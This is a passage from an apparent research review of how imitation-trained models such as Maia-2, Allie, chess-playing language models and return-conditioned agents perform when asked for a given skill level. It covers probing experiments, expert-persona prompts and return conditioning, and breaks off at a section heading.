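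This happens because a few moves decide most games. Many positions have either one obvious move or several good ones, and choosing a different good move from the human's does no harm. Suppose a model makes a losing mistake on 1% of its moves. It will make at least one such mistake in about a third of its 40-move games, but removing all of them would raise its move-matching accuracy by at most one percentage point.

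### Why the highest ratings are hard to imitate

Suppose two moves look equally natural, but one loses to a five-move combination. A 2500-rated player usually sees the combination and avoids the losing move. A network that cannot calculate the combination also cannot predict which move the player will reject, so its best prediction is 50% for each. If it samples from that prediction, it will play the losing move half the time, far more often than the players it imitates do.

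Greedy decoding can't fix this, because the network can't distinguish the better of the two moves. That may be why greedy play recovered only 124 points, or about a third, of Allie's shortfall against 2500-rated players. The same limitation does little harm against 1100-rated players, who often miss the combination too.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) offers more direct evidence that calculation matters for the strongest players. Its model takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely and re-ranks them to predict what the human played. Carlson trained two versions that were identical except that one also received Stockfish's evaluations of those moves. The evaluations reduced the prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for players above 3000. The largest reduction, 41%, was in positions where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the human had avoided.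 A similar experiment in Go found a benefit for professionals and almost none for strong amateurs.

Search can make predictions of weaker chess players' moves less accurate. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding a little tree search to Maia lowered its move-matching accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. With Allie, search improved predictions only for players rated about 2300 and above. The two systems search differently, but both results suggest that choosing a move from the current position without looking ahead models weaker players well but experts poorly.

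Some networks can play well without search. Badanin cites one with 270 million parameters, fewer than Allie has, that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, though it has to evaluate every legal move separately. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF on games that an engine played against itself, and it was slightly stronger while running only once per move. A network can therefore reproduce the results of a great deal of calculation in a single pass, if the training data supply them. Human games record the move a player chose but not the lines the player considered and rejected. Allie's limit seems to come mainly from learning from such games, rather than from having only one pass per move.

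Scarce data probably makes the problem worse. A rating of 2500 is higher than 99.6% of Lichess players' ratings. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues halved Allie's training data, its accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point, while doubling the network's size raised it by only 0.3 points. Above 3000, there is little genuine human data. Carlson found that bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules produced between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered data at that level, and judges Maia-3's rating input unreliable above 2600. But scarcity can't fully explain Allie's problem, because the version with adaptive search learned from the same games and still played about evenly with 2500-rated players.

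Many opponents also complained that Allie blundered late in the game, even though its move-matching accuracy rises as the game goes on. The likely explanation is that endgames contain many forced or obvious moves, which raise average accuracy, and a few positions where one mistake loses the game.

Time pressure may contribute as well. People play badly when they are about to run out of time, and Allie learned from whole games, including these rushed moves. Its input includes how much time each player started with but not how much is left, so it can't distinguish a rushed endgame from a calm one and imitates a mixture of the two. Monroe and colleagues excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock when they trained Maia-3, which could reduce this problem.

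### Online blitz ratings and over-the-board ratings

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues write that Allie with adaptive search is as strong as a grandmaster, because 2500 is the usual threshold for grandmaster play. That threshold is a FIDE rating, which is based on over-the-board games, whereas Allie's opponents were rated 2500 in Lichess blitz. Calculating a performance rating with FIDE's method doesn't convert Lichess ratings into FIDE ratings. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that online ratings run significantly higher than US Chess Federation ratings, so a Lichess rating of 2500 probably indicates a weaker player than a FIDE rating of 2500.

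Such differences can be large. The network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations has a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, but a rating of 2299 in the tournament between programs that Monroe and colleagues ran. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which reviews how researchers rate chess models, warns that such ratings can't be fairly compared across papers. It calls games against people on a live platform the gold standard, because they put a model on the same scale as human players. Allie's study meets that standard, but only for Lichess blitz.

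Slower games might also change the result. With more time, people can calculate further and make fewer mistakes, so Allie without search might fall behind at a rating below 2100. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues leave slower games to future work.

### Maia-3 and other recent models

No later study appears to have repeated Allie's test. The project's website, Maia Chess, advertises an engine that can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600, but the published evidence for the newer Maia models is about predicting moves. Tang and colleagues' experiment with people measured how often players asked for a rematch, which they did after 41.2% of games against Maia-2 and 40.3% against Maia. The strength ratings in the Maia-3 paper are for Leela-CF, which was trained on engine games and doesn't imitate people. Maia-3 predicts strong players' moves more accurately than Allie does, so it may well play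 better at high ratings, but Allie also predicted moves better than Maia and gained no advantage from that against 2500-rated opponents.

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) built a model that takes the rating from a written prompt. Its choice of moves shifts smoothly as the stated rating changes. They too judged the model by how well it predicts moves.

Badanin did measure strength, but CHSM8's base model takes no rating as input. It learned from games between players rated 1800 or above on Lichess, and always plays its most likely legal move. Against a weakened version of Stockfish it reached 1837, on a scale that is neither Lichess's nor FIDE's. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised that to 1890, a gain of 53 points from a 400-point increase in the minimum player rating. The players' average rating may have risen by much less than 400 points, and the two scales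 differ, but the small gain fits the result for Allie, which also gained less from strong players' games than their ratings would suggest.

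## What changes inside a chess model when it plays a weaker player

When Maia-2 is given a low rating and leaves a piece open to capture, the network may no longer detect the danger, or it may detect the danger and still select a move that ignores it. The move is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers have to look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes to get from a board position to a move. Loosely, a network "knows" a fact if a probe can read it from the activations, and "uses" the fact if it affects the choice of move.

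### A skill estimate from the moves alone

Karvonen found evidence that a network can infer skill from moves alone by studying two small language models, with 25 and 50 million parameters. The models learned to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text.

Karvonen then trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap was small because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so any guess in the middle was fairly close. A second probe had the clearer task of distinguishing players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% for untrained networks of the same sizes. Probes can learn from untrained networks because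 even random weights pass on some information about the moves, so training accounts for only about 20 percentage points of the accuracy.

To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a "skill vector" that an experimenter can add to or subtract from the model's activations during a game. Each model played 5,000 games per setting against Stockfish at its weakest level, rated roughly 1300. The table gives the models' scores.

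| Model and start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25M, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50M, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25M, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops after subtraction are weak evidence, because almost any interference with a network's activations could make it play worse, while improving its play by accident is much harder. The improvements from a normal start were small and may be slightly inflated, since Karvonen reports the best of several settings. Karvonen puts the average rating in the training games, 1690, above the models' own strength. If a model is already imitating players better than itself, pushing it towards even higher skill can bring out little extra ability.

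Starting games with twenty random moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%. As with Codex, the cause could be unfamiliar input or an inference that the players were weak. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, but it had only two labels and had never seen games like these. Adding the skill vector raised the score to 43.2% with positions just as strange, which is stronger evidence that the model had inferred weak play. Because the vector recovered half of the drop, at least that half did not come from an inability to play these positions. In a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), Karvonen leaves open whether the other half reflects a real inability or just the crudeness of adding one vector.

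### One position at eleven ratings

Karvonen's experiment shows that an estimate of skill affects play, but it doesn't show which part of the computation the estimate changes. Jiao and colleagues studied that question in Maia-2, where they could change the rating while keeping the position fixed.

Maia-2 was run on Lichess positions at all 11 of its rating categories, with both players always given the same rating. In 2.28 million positions, its choice switched from an inferior move to the best one as the rating rose, and never switched back. The study kept only the 1,147,280 of these positions in which the move at the lowest rating was a blunder, meaning it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

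They also wrote definitions of 172 chess concepts that a program can check on the current board without looking ahead. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks (one piece attacking two others), pins (a piece that cannot move without exposing its king), king safety and open files. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rated move did not, so the list is relevant to the blunders.

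Probes read the concepts about as accurately at low ratings as at high ones, so a low rating does not remove this knowledge. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept and rating, on balanced sets where guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of Maia-2's two transformer blocks (the stages in which the rating enters) and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the rating slightly changes the form of the information.

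### Recovering the better move

High probe accuracy does not show that a network uses the detected information, which may be left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026), a probe detected pins from a different chess network's activations, but shifting the activations along the "pin" direction rarely changed the recommended move. A control direction for a looser pattern, a king in line with an enemy piece, had a larger effect on the network's evaluations.

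Jiao and colleagues therefore tried to recover the better moves from the low-rating activations. In one experiment they retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which converts the last 1,024 activations into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. They froze everything before it, so the activations stayed the same. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the best move as the correct answer.

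In the other experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified features related to a concept. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks activations into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once. As a control, they amplified random features. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in positions not used in the retraining or tuning.

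| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new output layers closed most of the gap between low and high ratings. Each layer is a linear map, which can only reweight what the activations already contain, so the low-rating activations must have contained enough information to pick out most of the best moves. When Jiao and colleagues trained the layers only on activations from the highest rating, the layers still scored 80.0% in the lowest band, so they didn't need training on low-rating activations to extract that information.

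Amplifying features recovered less, but its gains are harder to attribute to teaching the network something new. Amplifying the random features in the same way barely helped. Amplification also improved the moves while changing the accuracy of the existing probes, which measure the network's knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

### How far the result reaches

These experiments support the view that Maia-2 retains knowledge at low ratings and uses it differently. The jump from 14.4% to 82.8% is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers chose only positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating category and plays the best move at the highest. Its score at the lowest category is therefore zero, and the 14.4% comes entirely from the other category in the band, 1100 to 1199. The retrained layers recovered moves that Maia-2 would have made if given a higher rating.

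The selection also leaves out every position that Maia-2 gets wrong at all ratings, where it may lack the knowledge. Tang and colleagues found a lasting switch to the best move in about 22% of positions, and about half of the switches that Jiao and colleagues found started from a blunder. These figures suggest that the selected type makes up very roughly one position in ten.

The retrained layers are also limited to their own concepts. When Jiao and colleagues used each layer on positions selected for other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original output layer in every band except the lowest. They reasonably take this as evidence that retraining did not simply produce a stronger player overall. But it also means that choosing the layer for a position provides part of the answer. A layer trained for "the opponent's piece on e4 has too few defenders" is only given positions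 where the best move acts on that weakness, so it can do well by raising the scores of captures on e4. In a real game, something would have to decide which of the 71 layers to use, and noticing what matters in a position is a large part of chess skill. A single output layer trained on all the concepts together would be a fairer test.

The stability of the probes is also less surprising because Maia-2 extracts features from the board before it uses the rating. Those features are therefore identical at every rating, and the later blocks only have to preserve them. Simple facts, such as which pieces have too few defenders, may well be available that early.

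Earlier probes of the same model gave a more mixed result. Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from Maia-2's activations at high ratings than at low ones. Two simpler facts, whether a player has both bishops and whether a player can capture the queen, did not vary in this way. The two studies are compatible, because the list of 172 concepts includes both of those facts but not the overall evaluation. At low ratings, the network seems to keep simple facts about the board, but its judgment of who stands better seems to become less accurate, or at least harder to read. If so, weak play involves losing some knowledge as well as using knowledge differently.

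### Deeper layers at higher ratings

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, by David Litman, examines where in the network the computation happens. It uses a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 with eight layers, each containing 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much a particular move's score changed. Litman then calculated the average depth of the heads that influence the move, weighting each layer by the size of these changes.

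For moves that fork the king and queen, the average depth increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500, depending on the forking piece, and it rose with every 100-point step. About half of the increase came between 700 and 1000. Maia-2 puts all players rated below 1100 in one category, so experiments on it would miss the increase in that range.

One head in the third layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, while two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. By 2500, those two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads.

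The network also gives strong moves more probability at high ratings, but this doesn't explain the shift in depth in general. Litman tested moves that lose a piece, which became less probable as the rating rose, and the heads that influenced them still shifted 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. The shift for these bad moves also shows that using deeper layers isn't what makes a move good.

Whether this agrees with the Maia-2 results depends on what the deeper heads compute. The steady third-layer head fits the idea that the model keeps basic knowledge of the board at low ratings, and the growing influence of deeper heads fits the idea that it uses this knowledge more at high ratings. But the deeper heads might also compute something at 2500 but not at 700, which would be a difference in knowledge. Removing a head cannot distinguish these cases, because it has little effect either if the head computes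 nothing useful or if later layers don't use its output. Probing the deeper heads' output for forks at both ratings would help distinguish them.

Litman interprets the deeper heads as performing more specialised calculations, such as finding squares from which a knight could fork two pieces. That is plausible, but an earlier result is a reason for caution. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) re-examines a head in a smaller Maia-3 that had looked like a fork detector because removing it lowered the scores of knight forks far more than removing any other head did. The head had almost no effect on pawn forks. It raised the scores of knight moves that make real threats and strongly lowered those of pointless knight moves.

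### Knowledge of future moves

All 172 concepts describe the current board, but strong players also calculate several moves ahead. The results for Allie suggest that this calculation matters most at the top of the rating scale. Jiao and colleagues say their test does not measure planning, which they leave to future work. A model given a low rating could still represent that a knight is undefended but no longer calculate that capturing it loses the game.

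Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero internally represents future moves and relies on them in some positions. Leela was trained to win rather than to imitate people.

Leela can also compute a combination and then fail to play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into moves, as if that layer were the last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. The usual signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The later layers tended to favour safer moves. When they adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

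This shows that a chess network can fail to use its knowledge of future moves, as well as its knowledge of the current board. But Leela has no rating input and wasn't imitating a weak player, so the result only makes the same explanation more plausible for Maia. In Litman's study of Maia-3, the shift to deeper layers at higher ratings was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves. This is weak evidence against the idea that a higher rating mainly adds look-ahead, since the shift should then be larger for longer combinations. Average depth is a coarse measure, though, and a direct test would repeat the look-ahead experiments on Maia-3 at a low and a high rating.

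### Language models

Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way when a prompt asks them to imitate a novice. Testing this would require a reliable way to set the level of imitation and a separate measure of the model's knowledge, both of which are much easier to get in chess than in ordinary language. The researchers also say that their results are not evidence of deliberate concealment. Maia-2 is trained to predict weak players' mistakes, and it can do this without discarding what it computes about the board.

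Language models can contain a correct answer but give a wrong one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe read the correct value from the final layer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, about 37 times chance. But the model was failing to retrieve a value, not imitating a weak author, so the result doesn't show what changes inside a model when it is asked for novice-level work.

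## Prompts that name an expert author

Maia-2 and Allie receive a rating through a dedicated input. Users of a general language model have to describe the skill level in words, and many open with a claim such as "you are a world-class programmer". The mixture formula implies that such a claim can raise performance only if texts containing it are better than average in the training data and the model is not already imitating the best authors in that data.

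### Grandmasters in the header

Chess players exchange games as plain text in a format called PGN. A few header lines give the players' names, ratings and the result, and the moves follow. A language model trained on enough of these files can play chess by continuing one, so the header is a natural place to ask for strong play.

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model that turned out to play full games of chess well. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess and prompted it with a game header that listed Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. Carlini wrote that the high ratings don't matter much, but did not compare different headers.

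Mathieu Acher compared two game headers in the blog post *Debunking the Chessboard*. The model played 439 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. Most used a header for a world championship match between Carlsen (2885) and Ian Nepomniachtchi (2812), while 99 used a header for a tournament in Rennes between two invented players rated 2737 and 2612. At temperature 0, with illegal moves counted as losses, the model's performance rating was 1742 under the first header and 1752 under the second.

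So Carlsen's name made no detectable difference over 99 games, which give a margin of error of about 70 rating points either way. The test is weak evidence about the effect of ratings in general, because both headers describe elite players, rated roughly 1,000 points above the model's actual strength. A header for two 1200-rated players would have been much more informative.

Both headers give White as the winner, so a model that relied on that result while playing Black would predict a losing player's moves. The model did perform slightly worse as Black (1671) than as White (1715), but White's usual first-move advantage could explain the difference. In 49 games, the model wrote "1-0", which means a White win, instead of a move. It was playing Black in 48 of those games and was clearly losing in 44 of the 48, so the output seems to depend more on the position than on the header.

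Siu and Istead used the same model as a baseline for their own system and varied the header more widely. One version named Carlsen and Kasparov, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The other left the names blank and gave the real players' ratings and the time control. They measured how often the model's move matched the one actually played, excluding each side's first five moves. The second header raised the match rate from 54.1% to 55.0% on blitz games and from 53.9% to 54.9% on rapid games.

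The rapid test alone has more than 100,000 positions, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance, and the header does affect the model's predictions. But the gain is small, and the ratings may account for only part of it, because the two versions also differ in names and time control. The test measures prediction, so it can't show whether the grandmaster header made the model play better chess.

The training data may partly explain why a rating matters so little here when it matters so much to Maia-2. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper saying that the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in the same way, which is a guess, the model saw few games by weak players. It would then have little to imitate when the prompt gives a low rating, and a high rating would describe roughly how it plays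 by default.

Another reason is that the moves carry the same information as the header. Karvonen's probes could estimate a player's skill from the moves alone, so after twenty moves a header may add little. Maia-2 is given only the current position, so it has to rely on the rating.

Carlini's post gives an example in which the moves were better evidence of what would come next than the header was. When White brought out the king on the second move, which players do as a joke, the model replied by bringing out its own king. This reply is terrible, but it is plausible even in a game with Carlsen's name in the header, because Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once played exactly that. A header that names a great player prompts the model to produce what would appear in such a game, which is usually but not always strong play.

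Carlini also ran a cleaner test on several thousand Lichess puzzles. Each position came from a real game, and a program constructed a second sequence of moves, legal but absurd, that led to the same position. In the example Carlini shows, one side gives up its queen for no reason. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the absurd histories as after the real ones.

Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred that the players were weak, or that the strange moves may have made it lose track of the board. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Both were also possible in Karvonen's experiment with random opening moves, which used a much smaller model. Adding a skill vector there recovered about half of the lost score, so inferred weakness is a serious possibility. In these tests, a record of bad moves hurt play much more than any change of header.

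### ChessGPT at four ratings

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, directly tested prompts that state a player's rating. They further trained an open 2.8-billion-parameter language model on chess books, forum posts, annotated games and 17.5 million Lichess games with their headers intact. They also included 440,000 professional games and 3 million games between chess engines, so the data covered a very wide range of labelled skill levels.

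Each test prompt contained a position from a Lichess game and a rating that the researchers wrote into the header, and the model had to choose the next move. Stockfish ranked all the legal moves in each position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the model's score was the average rank of its choices. Random moves would score about 0.5.

| Stated rating | Score as White | Score as Black |
|---|---|---|
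| 700–1000 | 59.4% | 51.9% |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9% | 53.0% |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6% | 52.0% |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8% | 52.2% |

Nearly all of these scores have a margin of error of about one point, so the rating made no measurable difference. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned an average policy for all ratings because its training did not emphasise the header. They show that the model gives little attention to the rating fields in one example prompt, which is weak evidence.

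I don't think this result shows much about ratings, because the scores are too close to random. A model that picks moves almost at random can't play noticeably worse when the header gives a rating of 700. ChessGPT is also stronger than these scores suggest. When Siu and Istead gave the same model a header and a game to continue, its move matched the human's in about 43% of positions. If those matching moves had an average rank of 90% and the rest were random, the model would score about 67%, well above what Feng and colleagues measured.

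Their prompt most likely failed to bring out the model's ability. In the example they print, a written instruction to choose a move based on the ratings interrupts the game record just where the next move should come. In a test of finding checkmate in one move, telling the model that such a move existed raised its success rate from 26.5% to 71.4%. This hint about the answer is much easier to use than a rating, but the result shows that one sentence in the prompt can greatly improve this model's performance.

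### Labels that describe the training data

In ordinary text, nobody checks whether an author who claims to be an expert is one. Developers can avoid this problem by labelling the training data themselves and then requesting the best label when they use the model.

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a language model, on texts that each began with a code. The codes named the kind of source, and for product reviews they included the number of stars. A user could choose a code to get matching text. The stars record how much the reviewer liked the product, so asking for five gets an enthusiastic review rather than a well-written one. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues cite CTRL as the framework for Allie's rating input, which is probably the best example of a skill label attached during training. The rating input worked well for ratings up to about 2100.

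The Codex researchers also cited CTRL when they discussed how to reduce bugs. They proposed labelling the training code by quality, then prompting the model with the "high quality" label when generating code. The model would still learn from all the code, including the bad code that filtering would remove. The label would also be based on measured quality.

Korbak and colleagues tested this kind of training in 2023, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They automatically scored each small piece of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it according to its score. When generating text, they always supplied the "good" marker. They tried to reduce offensive text, leaked personal details, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. Of the methods they compared, this conditional training gave the best overall trade-off, and it cut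 undesirable text by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pre-training.

That result is limited by what the scorer measures. A program can follow the style guide and still be wrong, so training on these labels doesn't teach a model to produce correct code when asked for "good" code. Labels for bugs would have to come from tests, and labels for security flaws from a security checker. *Asleep at the Keyboard* (2021), an early study of the security of GitHub Copilot's code, recommends pairing coding assistants with security-aware tools during both training and generation. Those tools could also supply the security labels.

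Web addresses are easier to obtain than other labels, because every page has one. In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each document's web address in front of it for most of training. Afterwards they could steer the model by putting an address in the prompt, and a made-up one, factquizmaster.com, improved its answers to common-knowledge questions. No training document came from that site, so the model must have generalised from the words in the name. It may have associated them with accuracy or simply with quizzes, and either association would help.

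As evidence of code quality, an author's name in a comment is weaker than a verified quality label but stronger than an unsupported claim of skill. Programmers do sign their files, and a respected programmer's files are probably better than average. But a name also indicates what projects and style to expect. If a model writes better code after a comment crediting a famous web developer, it might only be imitating well-maintained web libraries, whoever wrote them. To separate the effect of skill from the effects of project and style, an experimenter would need several famous names, several unknown names in the same format, and tasks unrelated to the work that made the famous programmers famous.

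### Expert personas in assistants

Most prompts that claim expertise are addressed to an assistant, and the evidence on these prompts is fairly consistent. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng et al., 2024) tested 162 roles, including occupations from several fields and relationships such as "friend", on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Adding a role did not improve accuracy over a prompt without one.

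They also found that accuracy rose considerably if they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. This gain could be luck rather than evidence that the right persona helps, because with 162 attempts at each question, one will often be right even if the roles only vary the wording. Automatic methods for choosing a role in advance did no better than choosing at random, as would be expected if the gain were luck.

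*Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from the Wharton School, used harder questions. It tested six models on graduate-level multiple-choice problems in science, engineering and law. The prompts described the models as experts in the right field, experts in the wrong field, or people with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler. Describing a model as an expert in the right field made no significant difference to accuracy, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Expertise in the wrong field changed little, and the low-knowledge personas often reduced accuracy.

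Those models are at least a year old, though I see no reason why stronger ones should respond more to an expert persona. A better objection is that multiple-choice tests measure only whether the model can find the right answer, and a persona can't supply a fact that the model never learned. A persona could still change how carefully a model checks a program or how much it explains, and these tests would miss that. They are good evidence against the belief that putting the word "physicist" in a prompt makes a model better at physics.

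Acher tried a persona in chess too, telling GPT-4 that it was a top international grandmaster. GPT-4 played at a rating of about 1300 and made illegal moves in 32% of its games against Stockfish. We can't tell whether the persona helped, because GPT-4 wasn't also tested without it, but it clearly didn't prevent illegal moves. Acher attributes the weak play to chat training, because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was much stronger. That is plausible, but the two models were also given different prompts and were probably trained on different chess data.

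### Why the claim adds so little

The simplest explanation is that claims of expertise are weak evidence. If 60% of the careful coders in the earlier example describe themselves as experts, and 50% of the careless ones do, a prompt containing only that claim lowers the weight on "careless" from 50% to 45% and the imitator's error rate from 22.5% to 20.9%. A prompt containing a single clean sample instead lowers the error rate to 18.5%. With one buggy sample, the error rate is 36.1%, and adding the claim lowers it only to 35.4%.

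A claim to be a beginner should change a model's prediction more than a claim to be an expert. People rarely pretend to be beginners, so a model should treat the claim as strong evidence. If 20% of careless coders and 1% of careful ones say that they are beginners, the weight on "careless" rises to 95% and the error rate to 38%. These percentages are invented, but they produce the same asymmetry as the Wharton report, in which expert personas had almost no effect and ignorant ones hurt performance.

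The other explanation is post-training. Developers reward an assistant for good answers whether or not the prompt asks for them, so it may already answer as well as it can without being told "you are an expert". This also predicts the asymmetry, since a prompt could then make its answers worse but not better.

To separate the two, we need models without post-training. If post-training were the only explanation, claims of skill should work well on base models. The closest case here is ChessGPT's base version, where the stated rating had no apparent effect, but that test was too weak to settle the question. The model's checkmate results are more suggestive. The note that a checkmate existed nearly tripled the base model's success rate, while the version that Feng and colleagues had trained further for conversation scored 59.4% without the note and 56.8% with it. We would expect this if later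 training makes a helpful cue redundant, although the cue concerned the task rather than the author.

Both explanations are probably right, for different models. Claims of expertise should have a limited effect on a base model because they are weak evidence of skill, and post-training should remove most of the remaining effect in an assistant. The labels that Korbak and colleagues used avoid both problems, because the researchers checked them against the text and the model had no further training to make them redundant.

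Examples of good work might help even where naming an expert author doesn't. Willison describes chess experiments in which three examples of valid input and expected output improved performance enormously. But examples also demonstrate the format, and models play terribly when they get the format wrong, so the gain may have nothing to do with skill. A fair comparison would hold the format fixed and vary the quality of the examples.

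### Asking for a novice

Teachers and researchers sometimes want a model to answer like a struggling student rather than an expert. This takes more than lowering the model's score. A toddler persona can lower its score without making it produce the mistakes that real learners make.

Jiao and colleagues cite two studies of simulated learners, by Benedetto and colleagues (2024) and Guo and colleagues (2026). In these studies, how faithfully the models matched a requested level depended on the model and on the scale used to describe proficiency, and simulated novices could retain expert reasoning. Jiao and colleagues also cite Yuan and colleagues (2026), who point out that a reply may sound like a novice's and still draw on knowledge the student would not have. A simulated pupil who gets the answer wrong but sets up the problem like a professional is no use to a teacher who wants to test an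 explanation.

The mixture formula doesn't predict this, because a statement that the author is a beginner is strong evidence that a good imitator should follow. Post-training is a more natural explanation, since it rewards correct answers and gives a model little practice at making a particular student's mistakes. Training data may also contribute. Students' finished essays reach the internet more often than their confused first attempts, whereas Lichess records all of its beginners' blunders.

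Siu and Istead found a similar drift in their own model, which has no assistant training. They built it by adding a prompt-reading component to a strong chess network whose weights they kept fixed. When the prompt gave a rating far below those in the training data, the model partly returned to stronger moves. No games below 600 were available because Lichess did not give out lower ratings at the time. They attribute the drift to the strong chess network, which the model falls back on when it has no data on players that weak.

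Maia-2 learned to play like a beginner from a vast number of real mistakes, each labelled with the rating of the player who made it. An assistant asked to act as a beginner has had no comparable training, so it may have to guess what a beginner would get wrong.

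## Agents asked for a higher score than their data contain

Naming an expert in a prompt can at best get a model to imitate the strongest authors in its data. A user who wants more could ask for a level that no demonstrator reached. This is hard to express in words but easy with scores. If a model was trained on games that ended with 10, 20 or 30 points, a user can still ask it for 60. Researchers have tested such requests mainly on agents, which here means programs that choose actions in a game or simulated world.

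### Return conditioning

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and its return is the total reward it earned. In return conditioning, developers label each recorded action with the return that followed it. They train a model to predict the action from the situation and the label, p(action | state, return), and then run it with a high return as the label. The method is still imitation learning, since the return is only a label.

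*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known system of this kind. Its network processes an episode as a repeating sequence of the return still to come, the state and the action. If an experimenter requests 100 points and the first action earns 10, the program lowers the request to 90 for the next action, and so on until the episode ends. *RvS* (2021) describes a simpler version with a small network that receives only the current state and the requested return.

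Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what a perfectly trained model would do:

p(a|s,g) = p(a|s) · p(g|s,a) / p(g|s)

Here s is the state, a is an action and g is the requested return, and the probabilities on the right describe the demonstrators. The model starts from their usual actions and gives more weight to those that more often led to g. If no demonstrator ever earned g from state s, then p(g|s) is zero and the formula divides by zero. Perfect imitation is therefore undefined for returns higher than any in the data, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its network generalises.

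### Imitating the best attempts

An agent conditioned on return can outperform its demonstrator even when the requested score already appears in the data. In one of Chen, Lu and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and reach a door in a third. The recorded episodes came from a program that acted at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success, while a plain imitator succeeded 1.6% of the time.

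This is possible because a return, unlike a rating, describes one attempt rather than a player. A demonstrator's best attempts are better than their average, so a model that imitates only those attempts can have a higher average than the demonstrator without extrapolating. Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a plain imitator on only the successful episodes, and it did just as well, at 95.1%.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model will come close to the requested return under three conditions. The data must contain that return from the same starting point, an action must almost always have the same result in the same state, and the program must lower the requested return by exactly the reward received. The key-and-door task fits these conditions well, because a sequence of random actions that once reached the door will reach it again.

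The first condition is hard to meet in long tasks. If a demonstrator chooses the right action half the time, a perfect 20-step episode occurs about once in a million attempts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that even in a deterministic task, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length. They conclude that the best episodes in the data fundamentally limit the method.

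### Requests above the best recorded episode

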